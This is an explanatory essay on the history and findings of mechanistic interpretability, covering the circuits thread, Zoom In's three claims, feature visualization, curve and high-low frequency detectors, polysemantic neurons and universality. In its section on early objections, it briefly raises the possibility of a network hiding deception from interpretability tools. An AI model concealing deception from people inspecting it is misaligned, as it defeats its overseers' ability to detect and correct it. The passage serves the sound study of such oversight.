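# The Circuits Thread and Toy Models of Superposition as the Work of a Small Research Team

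## What the group wanted to do, and the background needed to follow it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network by reverse engineering the computations in its weights (the numbers it has learned) and activations (the numbers it computes from each input). A small group around Chris Olah, first at the AI company OpenAI and then at Anthropic, did some of the best-known early work between 2018 and 2022. They published a series of articles on an image classifier (the "circuits thread"), a mathematical framework for small language models, and *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of tiny networks that store more properties of their input than they have dimensions. Olah posed the question behind this work in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*: "Can we reverse engineer neural networks?" He added that interpretability research generally does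 not aim to do this.

### The binary and its missing source code

A compiled program, or binary, is a long run of machine instructions. Someone without the source code can still work out what the program does by finding out what each place in memory holds and what each instruction does to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out to do the same for language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Olah laid out the analogy in an informal note from June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A network's parameters (mostly its weights) correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and its activations to the program's memory. A neuron, or a particular combination of neurons, corresponds to a variable.

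His argument for taking the comparison seriously starts from the number of possible inputs. An image classifier takes many thousands of numbers as input, and the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with each number added, so nobody can understand the classifier just by testing inputs. Most software has the same problem, but programmers can still understand it because code is a finite description of what happens on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, even when there are hundreds of billions of them. Other researchers avoid the difficulty by studying networks with very few inputs, or by explaining behaviour near one example at a time, roughly as a saliency map does when it highlights the pixels that mattered in one picture.

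The comparison between a neural network and a compiled program has a weak spot. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes how people make ordinary software by writing down goals, then writing source code, and then compiling it. The variables exist because a programmer chose them. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the designers of a neural network set the rules of training, not the behaviour that results. So there may be no readable source to recover. Olah accepts that the whole enterprise depends on a network's activations splitting into separately understandable pieces, as a program's memory splits into variables. Researchers can only find out whether this happens by examining trained networks.

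The group was motivated partly by safety. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah pointed out that tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and that a system can behave correctly for the wrong reasons.

### Layers, weights and training

A neural network turns input numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations x₁, x₂, … in the layer before:

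a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The w's are the weights, one for each connection, and b is a constant called the bias. ReLU ("rectified linear unit") is the neuron's activation function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without ReLU or another function whose graph isn't a straight line, any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has no bias and has weights of 1.5 from a wheel detector, 1 from a window detector and −2 from a dog-fur detector. A picture that activates the wheel detector at 2 and the window detector at 1 gives the neuron an activation of 4. If the picture also activates the fur detector at 3, the sum drops to −2, which ReLU turns into zero. Readers can tell from the weights that this neuron detects cars and that fur counts as evidence against one, but only if they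 know what the three inputs respond to.

Weights usually start out random. During training, a single number called the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. For an image classifier, the loss is high when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. A procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The pattern of connections between neurons normally stays fixed during training.

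A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. Each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer, and the network applies the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position, so a curve detector works as well in the corner of a picture as in the middle. The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, perhaps five by five, with one weight for each relative position. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read these grids directly as pictures in *Zoom In*, the first article of the circuits thread. When the earlier neuron fires at a given position, it excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

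Current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer ("multilayer perceptron"), which contains neurons much like those above, processes each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and a last step turns that sum into a score for each possible next token. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 blocks. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two blocks and no MLP layers.

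### What it means for a direction to stand for something

A layer with 500 neurons produces 500 activations for any one input. These are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Each neuron is one axis. A direction is any fixed mixture of neurons, for example 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another.

A direction stands for a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve, when the activations reach further along that direction the more strongly the property is present. The group's word for a property that a network represents is "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the idea as a sum. If two features have the directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activation vector is

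x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

and so on for further features. They call a representation of this kind linear. The features themselves can be very complicated functions of the pixels; only the step from features to activations has to be this simple. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

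The idea that networks represent most things linearly is a hypothesis, but there is a decent reason to expect it, since weighted sums make up nearly all of a network's arithmetic and a later neuron can pick out a direction with one weighted sum. The hypothesis doesn't specify which directions represent features. In a word embedding, the axes have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. The group says that a layer has a privileged basis when its architecture makes its axes special in this way. It only makes sense to ask what a single neuron means in such a layer, and even there the neuron may have no simple meaning.

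### InceptionV1 and feature visualization

The group first tried all this on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained to name the objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection. It has around 10,000 distinct neurons, counting each neuron once rather than at every position in the image. Distill, the online journal that Olah helped found and that published the circuits thread, described this as "on a scale that a group effort could attack". Olah said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a fixed public model also lets everyone look at exactly the same neurons. OpenAI put up a website, Microscope, where anyone could look up a neuron and see what activated it.

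Olah's plan in the 2020 talk had two difficult steps: understand all the neurons correctly, then understand the weights that connect them. The neurons had to come first because a weight can't be interpreted without knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to. Researchers had long inspected the weights of a network's first layer, where the inputs are red, green and blue, but had mostly ignored the weights in later layers. To interpret those, they needed a way to find out what a neuron in the middle of the network detects.

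Feature visualization was the group's main tool for this. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert choose a neuron and start from an image of random noise. They calculate how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjust the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeat. Most of their pictures took 2,560 steps. This is gradient descent applied to the image instead of the network's weights, which stay fixed.

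Done naively, this fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. One remedy is to randomly shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to a few per cent and rotate it by up to five degrees before every step, so that a pattern that works only in one exact position gains little. The article's larger technical contribution was to adjust a sum of waves instead of individual pixels, with coarse and fine waves scaled to carry equal energy, and to separate colours that tend to occur together. The pictures improved a good deal, though the three researchers could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

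The researchers optimised images instead of relying only on the photographs that excite a neuron most, because photographs mix causes with things that happen to accompany them. If a neuron fires for dogs on grass, the photographs alone may not show which of the two matters, whereas everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation. However, optimisation tends to produce a single extreme example. For one neuron in a middle layer, the image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images and optimised them to differ from one another as well, some had no eyes, and fur seemed the better description. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon close enough to fur in colour and texture to excite the neuron. The method therefore works best for generating guesses to check against real pictures.

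The article also reported an early sign of trouble for the whole plan, a neuron in a later layer that responded to the faces of cats and foxes and to the bodies of cars. The group later called such neurons polysemantic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units". They also tried random directions in activation space, which often looked interpretable, though less often than neurons did. They wrote that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published five years later, is largely a response to that problem.

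Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea of feature visualization in 2009. The group's version grew out of DeepDream, a 2015 Google project that filled photographs with hallucinated eyes and animals. Alexander Mordvintsev and Olah were among its creators. By 2017 the group had visualizations of every channel in InceptionV1. Google Research's accompanying announcement, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes the progression they could now see, from edges to textures, patterns, parts and objects. In March 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announced a follow-up article, a free software library called Lucid, and notebooks that let outsiders reproduce the pictures by pressing a button.

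### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

Olah was at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, when these articles came out. He had already tried using topology to describe how networks bend their data, and reducing activations to a few dimensions, but he later judged that neither worked well. In 2018 he began trying to explain neurons by their weights, according to the contribution notes in *Zoom In*. At OpenAI this became the work of the Clarity team, whose members at the time of the 2020 talk were Olah, Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. Olah presented the ideas in a keynote in 2019, and *Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 with three deliberately speculative claims about features, circuits and their recurrence across networks. By the time of the talk, the team thought it understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage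 in the early layers. Olah also said in the talk that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network as a whole.

Chris Olah led interpretability at OpenAI until December 2020, then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, which had 17 people when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2021. The circuits thread continued without a break, and *Curve Circuits* came out on 30 January 2021. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recalls that he and the other founders of Anthropic made interpretability central to the company and turned it towards language models. The transformer framework followed on 22 December 2021, and *Toy Models of Superposition*, with co-authors from Anthropic and Harvard, on 14 September 2022.

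"The group" is therefore a loose term. Of the nine authors Distill lists for the circuits thread as a whole, only Olah is also an author of the framework or of *Toy Models*. Cammarata and Goh stayed at OpenAI, where in May 2023 they both coauthored *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). That paper used the language model GPT-4 to write the kind of neuron explanations that people had earlier written by hand; the initial idea was Cammarata's. OpenAI was still publishing on circuits in November 2025. The main link between the work at OpenAI and the work at Anthropic is Olah, who brought a way of working with him.

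Two questions follow for each piece of work. The first is what it found and how much of that has held up. In 2021 Olah put the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood at 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions, so even a flawless result could cover very little. The second is what so few people needed to find it. InceptionV1 was free for anyone to study. The framework's toy models were small as well, but the ideas behind the framework came partly from experiments on large models, which ran on a company's computing cluster with software its engineers had built.

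## The 2020 essay Zoom In and its three claims

*Zoom In* begins with the microscope. Once biologists could see cells, they had a new kind of object to study, and cell biology became its own field rather than more careful zoology. Olah and colleagues wondered whether research on neural networks had reached a similar, if more modest, turning point. Most interpretability work looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behavior. Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if people instead spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and weights.

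The essay makes three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Zoom In defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weights between them. The team often worked on circuits with fewer than a dozen features. In the first two claims, they also asserted that people can rigorously study and understand features and circuits.

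Olah and colleagues modeled the format of their claims on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. His third, that cells form out of free material much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of a belief was worth stating even at that risk, and called their own claims "deliberately speculative". They also meant the claims partly as advice about how to look at networks, which makes them harder to refute because such advice can remain useful despite many counterexamples.

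### A feature that nobody expected

In 2020 researchers disagreed about whether neurons deep inside a network mean anything. Almost everyone accepted that the first layers contain edge detectors, but some papers suggested that image classifiers rely mainly on texture, and others that researchers had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. The essay's first example, the curve detector, is easy to believe because anyone might guess that a vision system needs one. High-low frequency detectors are a better test because the team did not expect them.

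A high-low frequency detector fires when one side of its patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the circuits thread, describes fifteen of these neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds most strongly to a certain orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They fire at photographs of a hummingbird's head feathers and a microphone's grille, both sharp against a blurred background. They also fire at watermark text, even though it doesn't mark the edge of an object. The team drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, rotated them, and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Every detector responded to a limited range of orientations.

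The strongest weights into all of these neurons come from the same two clusters of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to smooth texture. A detector for fine detail on the left has positive weights from the fine-texture cluster on its left side and negative weights on its right. The pattern is reversed for the smooth-texture cluster. Rotating this arrangement gives a detector for another orientation. To check that the clusters were real, the team factorised the weights, which means approximating a large table of numbers with a few simpler patterns. The two main factors responded to frequency, largely regardless of orientation.

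In the next layer, the detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons most strongly connected to them, eight detect boundaries in some form. Most of these eight respond regardless of which side is more detailed. This is a sensible use of the signal in photographs, where the background is often out of focus.

### How far to trust the pictures

Much of the team's work on neurons started from feature visualization, which means optimising an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Later researchers found serious problems with this method.

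Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show anything. They wired six units together at the end of InceptionV1. One is a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images, which is easy because optimisation starts from random noise. The circuit passes on the signal of, say, a feather neuron when the input is a photograph and that of a doughnut neuron when it is an optimised image. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

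That attack requires someone who wants to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined the unaltered network. They visualized last-layer neurons, each of which stands for one class, and compared the network's activations for these images with its activations for photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as activations for photographs of different classes. They became more similar only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the inputs that activate a neuron most and least reveal almost nothing about how it responds to other inputs, unless one already knows a great deal about the neuron.

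The theorem covers the worst case, and *Zoom In* has other evidence besides visualizations for most of its examples. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with photographs, which is close to the *Zoom In* team's own earlier advice. For high-low frequency detectors, the synthetic test images and the weights are decent evidence even without visualizations. The criticism matters more in later layers, where synthetic test images take much more work to make. The team also often used visualizations as "variable names" for neurons, as Olah put it in the 2020 talk.

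Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured what people learn from such pictures. They recruited more than 1,900 online workers and tested 767 units from nine image models. Each participant saw nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs excites it more. With photographs as the examples, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Optimised images helped less in every model where the comparison was possible. Scores fell sharply when the two test photographs were less extreme in how much they excited the unit.

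This supports the first claim only in a weak form, since telling the photograph that activates a unit most from the one that activates it least is much easier than knowing what the unit computes. The team had started with a favourable network, InceptionV1, as none of the newer models was easier to interpret and the most recent ones were harder.

### The dog-head circuit

ImageNet requires a classifier to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit through four layers. Some of its neurons detect dog heads facing left and others detect heads facing right. These neurons form two pathways that run side by side for three layers and inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. After that, neurons with positive weights from both pathways respond to a dog's head whichever way it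 faces.

Zoom In calls this pattern "unioning over cases". Because the pathways inhibit each other, the circuit behaves a little like the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The small grids of weights also show that a neuron for a head with a neck, for example, responds to the head only on the side where it belongs.

The network could have simply added up eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and the team was surprised that gradient descent had found a more sophisticated solution. Their account covers only the main route, and some parts of heads also influence the later neurons directly.

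It is easy to tell a plausible story about weights, so the second claim needs a test that could prove the story wrong. Olah described one such test in the talk. When the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as expected from the wiring diagram. But this was only one edit to one circuit, and the team's work on curve detectors was a much harder test of the claim.

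Edits of this kind matter because a neuron that is easy to interpret may contribute little to the network. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, gives the example of neurons that respond to a single output class, which once looked like a promising way to understand a network but turned out to be a side effect of training. The paper argues more broadly that most mechanistic interpretability describes what a trained network contains and neglects why training produced it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists features, circuits and human-readable algorithms as working assumptions that many researchers share informally. This suggests that the first two claims have shaped the field's research but have not become settled findings.

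### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron 4e:55, in a late layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used it to illustrate what they called polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A feature visualization showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately, which they took as evidence that the neuron was not detecting some subtle property shared by cat faces and cars.

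Polysemantic neurons undermine the plan of reading a network's weights one at a time. Suppose a neuron with five meanings connects to a later neuron that also has five. The single weight between them links each of the first neuron's meanings to each of the second's, which makes 25 connections. Training may have made the weight positive because wheels are evidence for cars, but the same weight also links wheels to the second neuron's four other meanings, and the first neuron's four other meanings to cars. Nobody can adjust or interpret one of the 25 connections separately, and other neurons may be cancelling the unwanted ones. A path through three such neurons has 125 combinations of meanings.

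The essay's third circuit suggested where such neurons come from. A middle layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, although one would expect another clean car detector there. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, the mixing might have reflected difficulty distinguishing them. But the network already had a pure car neuron, so the mixing looked "deliberate" in some sense.

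Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They guessed that it saves neurons, since the car signal doesn't need a neuron of its own, and that a later layer can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* later developed this guess into a theory.

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the essay's authors, rejected this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the famous examples and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In his account, the network's design made its later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools made them look more chaotic than they were. He finds that when almost the same model gets ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared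 with almost none in the original.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. If so, the essay was wrong to treat a feature visualization as confirmation, which Geirhos and colleagues advise against. The new account is easy to test, because V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars should also excite the neuron. It's less obvious how a V shape explains the neuron's response to cat legs. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

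Whether neurons are good units in language models is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in MLP layers give as sparse a description as the features from sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split a layer's activations into many learned directions. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A full account of one prediction would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it had a clear meaning.

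The first claim allows for all this, since it says that features are directions but not that each direction is a single neuron. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. OpenAI's summary, *multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man, and reports that most of the neurons in one version of CLIP were readily interpretable. CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron, or a neat combination of neurons, such as "California" and "city", that represented it. They suspected that the information lay along some other direction or in a more complex shape.

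### Do networks learn the same things?

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for the third claim, universality, "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several image classifiers with different architectures, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Both features belong to early vision, the part of InceptionV1 that the team knew best. The team understood fewer than a third of the neurons in the whole network well. In the talk, Olah also mentioned a possible exception to the first claim, since some networks that learn to play Atari games seemed largely not to form meaningful features.

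The essay also said that better evidence would require researchers to work out what a feature is, find it in many networks, and show that the same pattern of weights builds it each time. Neurons in two networks can fire on the same images while detecting different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* provided some of this evidence. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network, the detectors were again built from one fine-texture component and one smooth-texture component. The detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the residual network were all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. These are all convolutional networks for classifying photographs, so the comparison covers a narrow range of models.

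Olah and colleagues also extended the comparison to brains. They wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists then found, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons while mice looked at photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but that it predicted would all excite the neuron. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded at about 75 per cent of the strength that their single best image produced.

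Many of the neurons divide their patch of the visual field in two. One part responds to a fixed pattern, and the other responds to any piece of a certain texture. In about three quarters of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. The match is good but incomplete, because the mouse neurons are defined primarily by how much variation each part tolerates and only secondarily by frequency. The idea was also already under discussion, since Olah and colleagues had thanked Sophia Sanborn, a coauthor of the mouse study, for discussing links to neuroscience with them in 2020. Even so, the mouse study is the best support so far for the third claim in vision.

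Language models have been less kind to it. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared models that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. If universality fails there, it should fail everywhere. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies and looked in the other copies for each neuron's closest match. Some correlation will appear by chance, or because both layers hold similar information in different arrangements, so they subtracted a baseline:

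excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among real neurons − best match among randomly mixed neurons)

In GPT2-medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160m and about 4 per cent in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues admit that no principled threshold exists, but the cut-off alone probably doesn't explain such a low figure. The neurons that did recur usually had clear meanings. One fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds that such neurons appear early in training and mostly persist, and that switching them off changes the model's predictions much more than switching off the rest.

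The same features could still recur along directions that aren't neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports this for small transformers. Two training runs learn different feature directions, but rotating the whole activation space of one run makes them match. Rotation preserves angles, so the features have the same arrangement relative to one another in both runs. This supports a version of the third claim, but it poses a problem for people who read weights, because the paper predicts that tools based on activations will carry over between models better than tools based on weights.

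A similar dispute concerns algorithms. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on the same task, modular addition (addition on a clock face), learned entirely different circuits. If tiny networks can do that, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for one task. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this with extensive evidence that the networks' representations share the same geometry.

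The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes a weak claim of universality from a strong one. The weak claim, which the survey considers supported, is that similar features, attention patterns and circuits keep turning up. The strong claim is that internal representations converge on one shared form, and how far they do so remains an open question. Olah and colleagues explained in 2020 why the difference matters. If the strongest version were true, researchers could compile and consult a "periodic table of visual features". If universality were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

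### Interpretability as a natural science

Zoom In ends with an argument about standards for interpretability research. Olah and colleagues argue that interpretability in 2020 was in a state described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in which a field has no shared view of what to study or how to judge results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, as elsewhere in machine learning, and others wanted user studies, as in software design. Both measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, and asking whether statements about it are true.

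Interesting statements about a whole network are hard to formulate and rarely true without exceptions. Statements about small circuits avoid these problems, though each one covers very little. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are changed, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. If the circuit is small enough, statements about its behaviour can be proved mathematically. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, but they gave no example of this for a whole network.

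*Zoom In* also defends qualitative work, pointing out that microscopes existed for about fifty years before scientists took them seriously and that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result. The history is fair, but it doesn't help anyone tell a real discovery from an appealing picture, and the problems with feature visualization show how much a field can need quantitative tests.

Early objections came from readers on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. One compared networks with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Predicting a cell one step ahead is trivial, but predicting it a million steps ahead may take brute force, so understanding the parts might not be enough to understand the whole. Another reader replied that trained networks differ from arbitrary computations because they learn from a world full of regular structure,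 such as trees and cars, and probably reflect it. This argument gives a reason for optimism but no evidence. A third reader doubted that very deep residual networks, in which each layer changes the data only slightly, would contain such readable steps. The high-low frequency detectors found in a residual network are a counterexample, but only for one early feature.

The objection most relevant to safety was that researchers might explain 95 per cent of a network's weights but miss something important, such as deception, in the other 5 per cent. One reply was to rebuild the network from the explained part alone and measure how much worse it performed. A large drop would count against the whole method. Another was that anything so important would stay hidden only if something were actively concealing it. A sceptic answered that networks already rely on patterns that people can't recognise,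 without any intent to hide them. The 95 per cent figure was hypothetical, and researchers are still far from reaching it for large language models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, cited in *Media Monitor*'s summary of the 2026 debate, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

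## Curve detectors, an algorithm read from weights and rewritten by hand

The most thorough result in the circuits thread concerns ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes how these neurons behave, and *Curve Circuits* describes how the network builds them from earlier neurons.

The team chose curves to test the disputed claim that neurons have understandable meanings, because curve detectors are only a modest step beyond edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input to trace every connection back to the pixels. Still, nobody trained InceptionV1 to find curves, and detecting them in ordinary photographs is a hard problem in classical computer vision.

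Each of the ten neurons responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in a particular orientation, and responds less as the curve turns away from it. Together they cover roughly the full circle of orientations. Brightness, colour and texture make little difference, although a change of colour across the curve slightly strengthens the response. Short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel, also strengthen it slightly. The team called this effect "combing" and had several explanations for it, none clearly better than the others.

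### Seven tests

Saying that a neuron detects curves can mean several things, and *Curve Detectors* separates four of them: that the curve itself causes the neuron to fire, rather than something that often accompanies curves; that the neuron responds to many kinds of curve; that it does not also detect something unrelated; and that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues listed seven tests, four of behaviour and three of weights.

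Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the team optimised for images that differed from one another. This is good evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, and it makes it unlikely that something else excites them just as strongly. But feature visualization only covers extreme activations, so it would miss a weak response to something else.

The team used photographs to study the rest of the activation range, mostly in one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11 per cent of cases. They sorted random image patches by how strongly each one excited it. Clean curves in the right orientation excited it most, and curves that were too flat, tilted or broken excited it less. Patches near zero mostly contained straight lines, and the most strongly inhibiting ones contained curves more than 45 degrees off. Many of the patches that excited it most showed clocks. To check that the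 neuron wasn't a clock detector, the team multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379, which gives each one's exact contribution to 3b:379 before ReLU. They then turned these contributions into pictures, which showed curves.

Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing the activations. His labels matched strong activations well, but he had marked many patches that weakly activated the neuron as unrelated to curves. Strong activations are also so rare that most of the patches he would call curves probably produce a weak response or none. The team attributed these mismatches partly to labelling errors. After hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves, and the contribution pictures showed faint curves he had missed.

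They also argued that strong activations matter more to the network, so they weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's output, which leaves a lot of room for the neuron to have a second meaning. The claim that the remainder is mostly error or noise relies on contribution pictures, which are themselves a form of feature visualization, so the labels are a less independent check than they first appear.

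Synthetic images avoid the labelling problem because the experimenter chooses each curve's orientation and radius. Some simple drawings excited a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The team also drew angles, which excited a neuron when one arm lined up with part of its curve. As the team rounded the corners step by step, the response grew stronger. The neurons therefore respond a little to shapes that aren't curves, which is what one would expect if they add up evidence for a curve piece by piece. The drawings also showed that the neurons are fragile, since a barely visible change in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. This test can't rule out that a neuron also responds to shapes the team didn't draw.

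To measure joint tuning, the team took patches that excited one detector, rotated them, and recorded the responses of the whole family. As one neuron's response faded, the next one's rose. This shows that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same feature, but not that the feature is a curve. The family's coverage of orientations had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team thought that "double curve" detectors, neurons that respond to curves in two very different orientations, partly filled them.

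The three remaining tests cover how the network builds the detectors, how later neurons use them, and whether a person can write a replacement. The incoming weights form a readable curve-detecting algorithm, and the team saw no sign of a second one. But they didn't understand the role of many small weights, which could produce a rare second meaning. In later layers, detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors as expected. This is weaker evidence, because a neuron with two meanings could also feed a circle detector.

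Olah and colleagues concluded that any other trigger must be rare or weak, a conclusion about as strong as the tests support. Naming a neuron also takes some judgement. In the next layer, 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with confusing responses at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

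### From edges to curves

InceptionV1 starts with Gabor filters, which each respond to edges in a particular orientation. The next layers combine these into rough line detectors, and then into cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors. The curve detectors in mixed3b combine the cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors. The step from early curve detectors to those in mixed3b is the easiest to read from the weights.

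A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each late one. When both respond to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. A long curve is made of short pieces, each running along its tangent, so the late detector fires most when the early detector fires at every point along the curve. An early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same path. If the two detectors' orientations differ only slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the orientations match better.

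In symbols, for a late detector with orientation θ,

late(θ) = ReLU( Σ W(φ→θ, d) · early(φ, d) + other inputs )

where φ is the orientation of an early detector, d is one of the 25 positions in the grid, and the sum runs over all early detectors and positions. The inhibition probably does something useful here. Early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, which the team called "echoes", and the late ones don't. The grids leave out one detail, because InceptionV1 passes these signals through a narrow intermediate step with its own ReLU. The team multiplied the weights on either side of that step together and ignored the ReLU.

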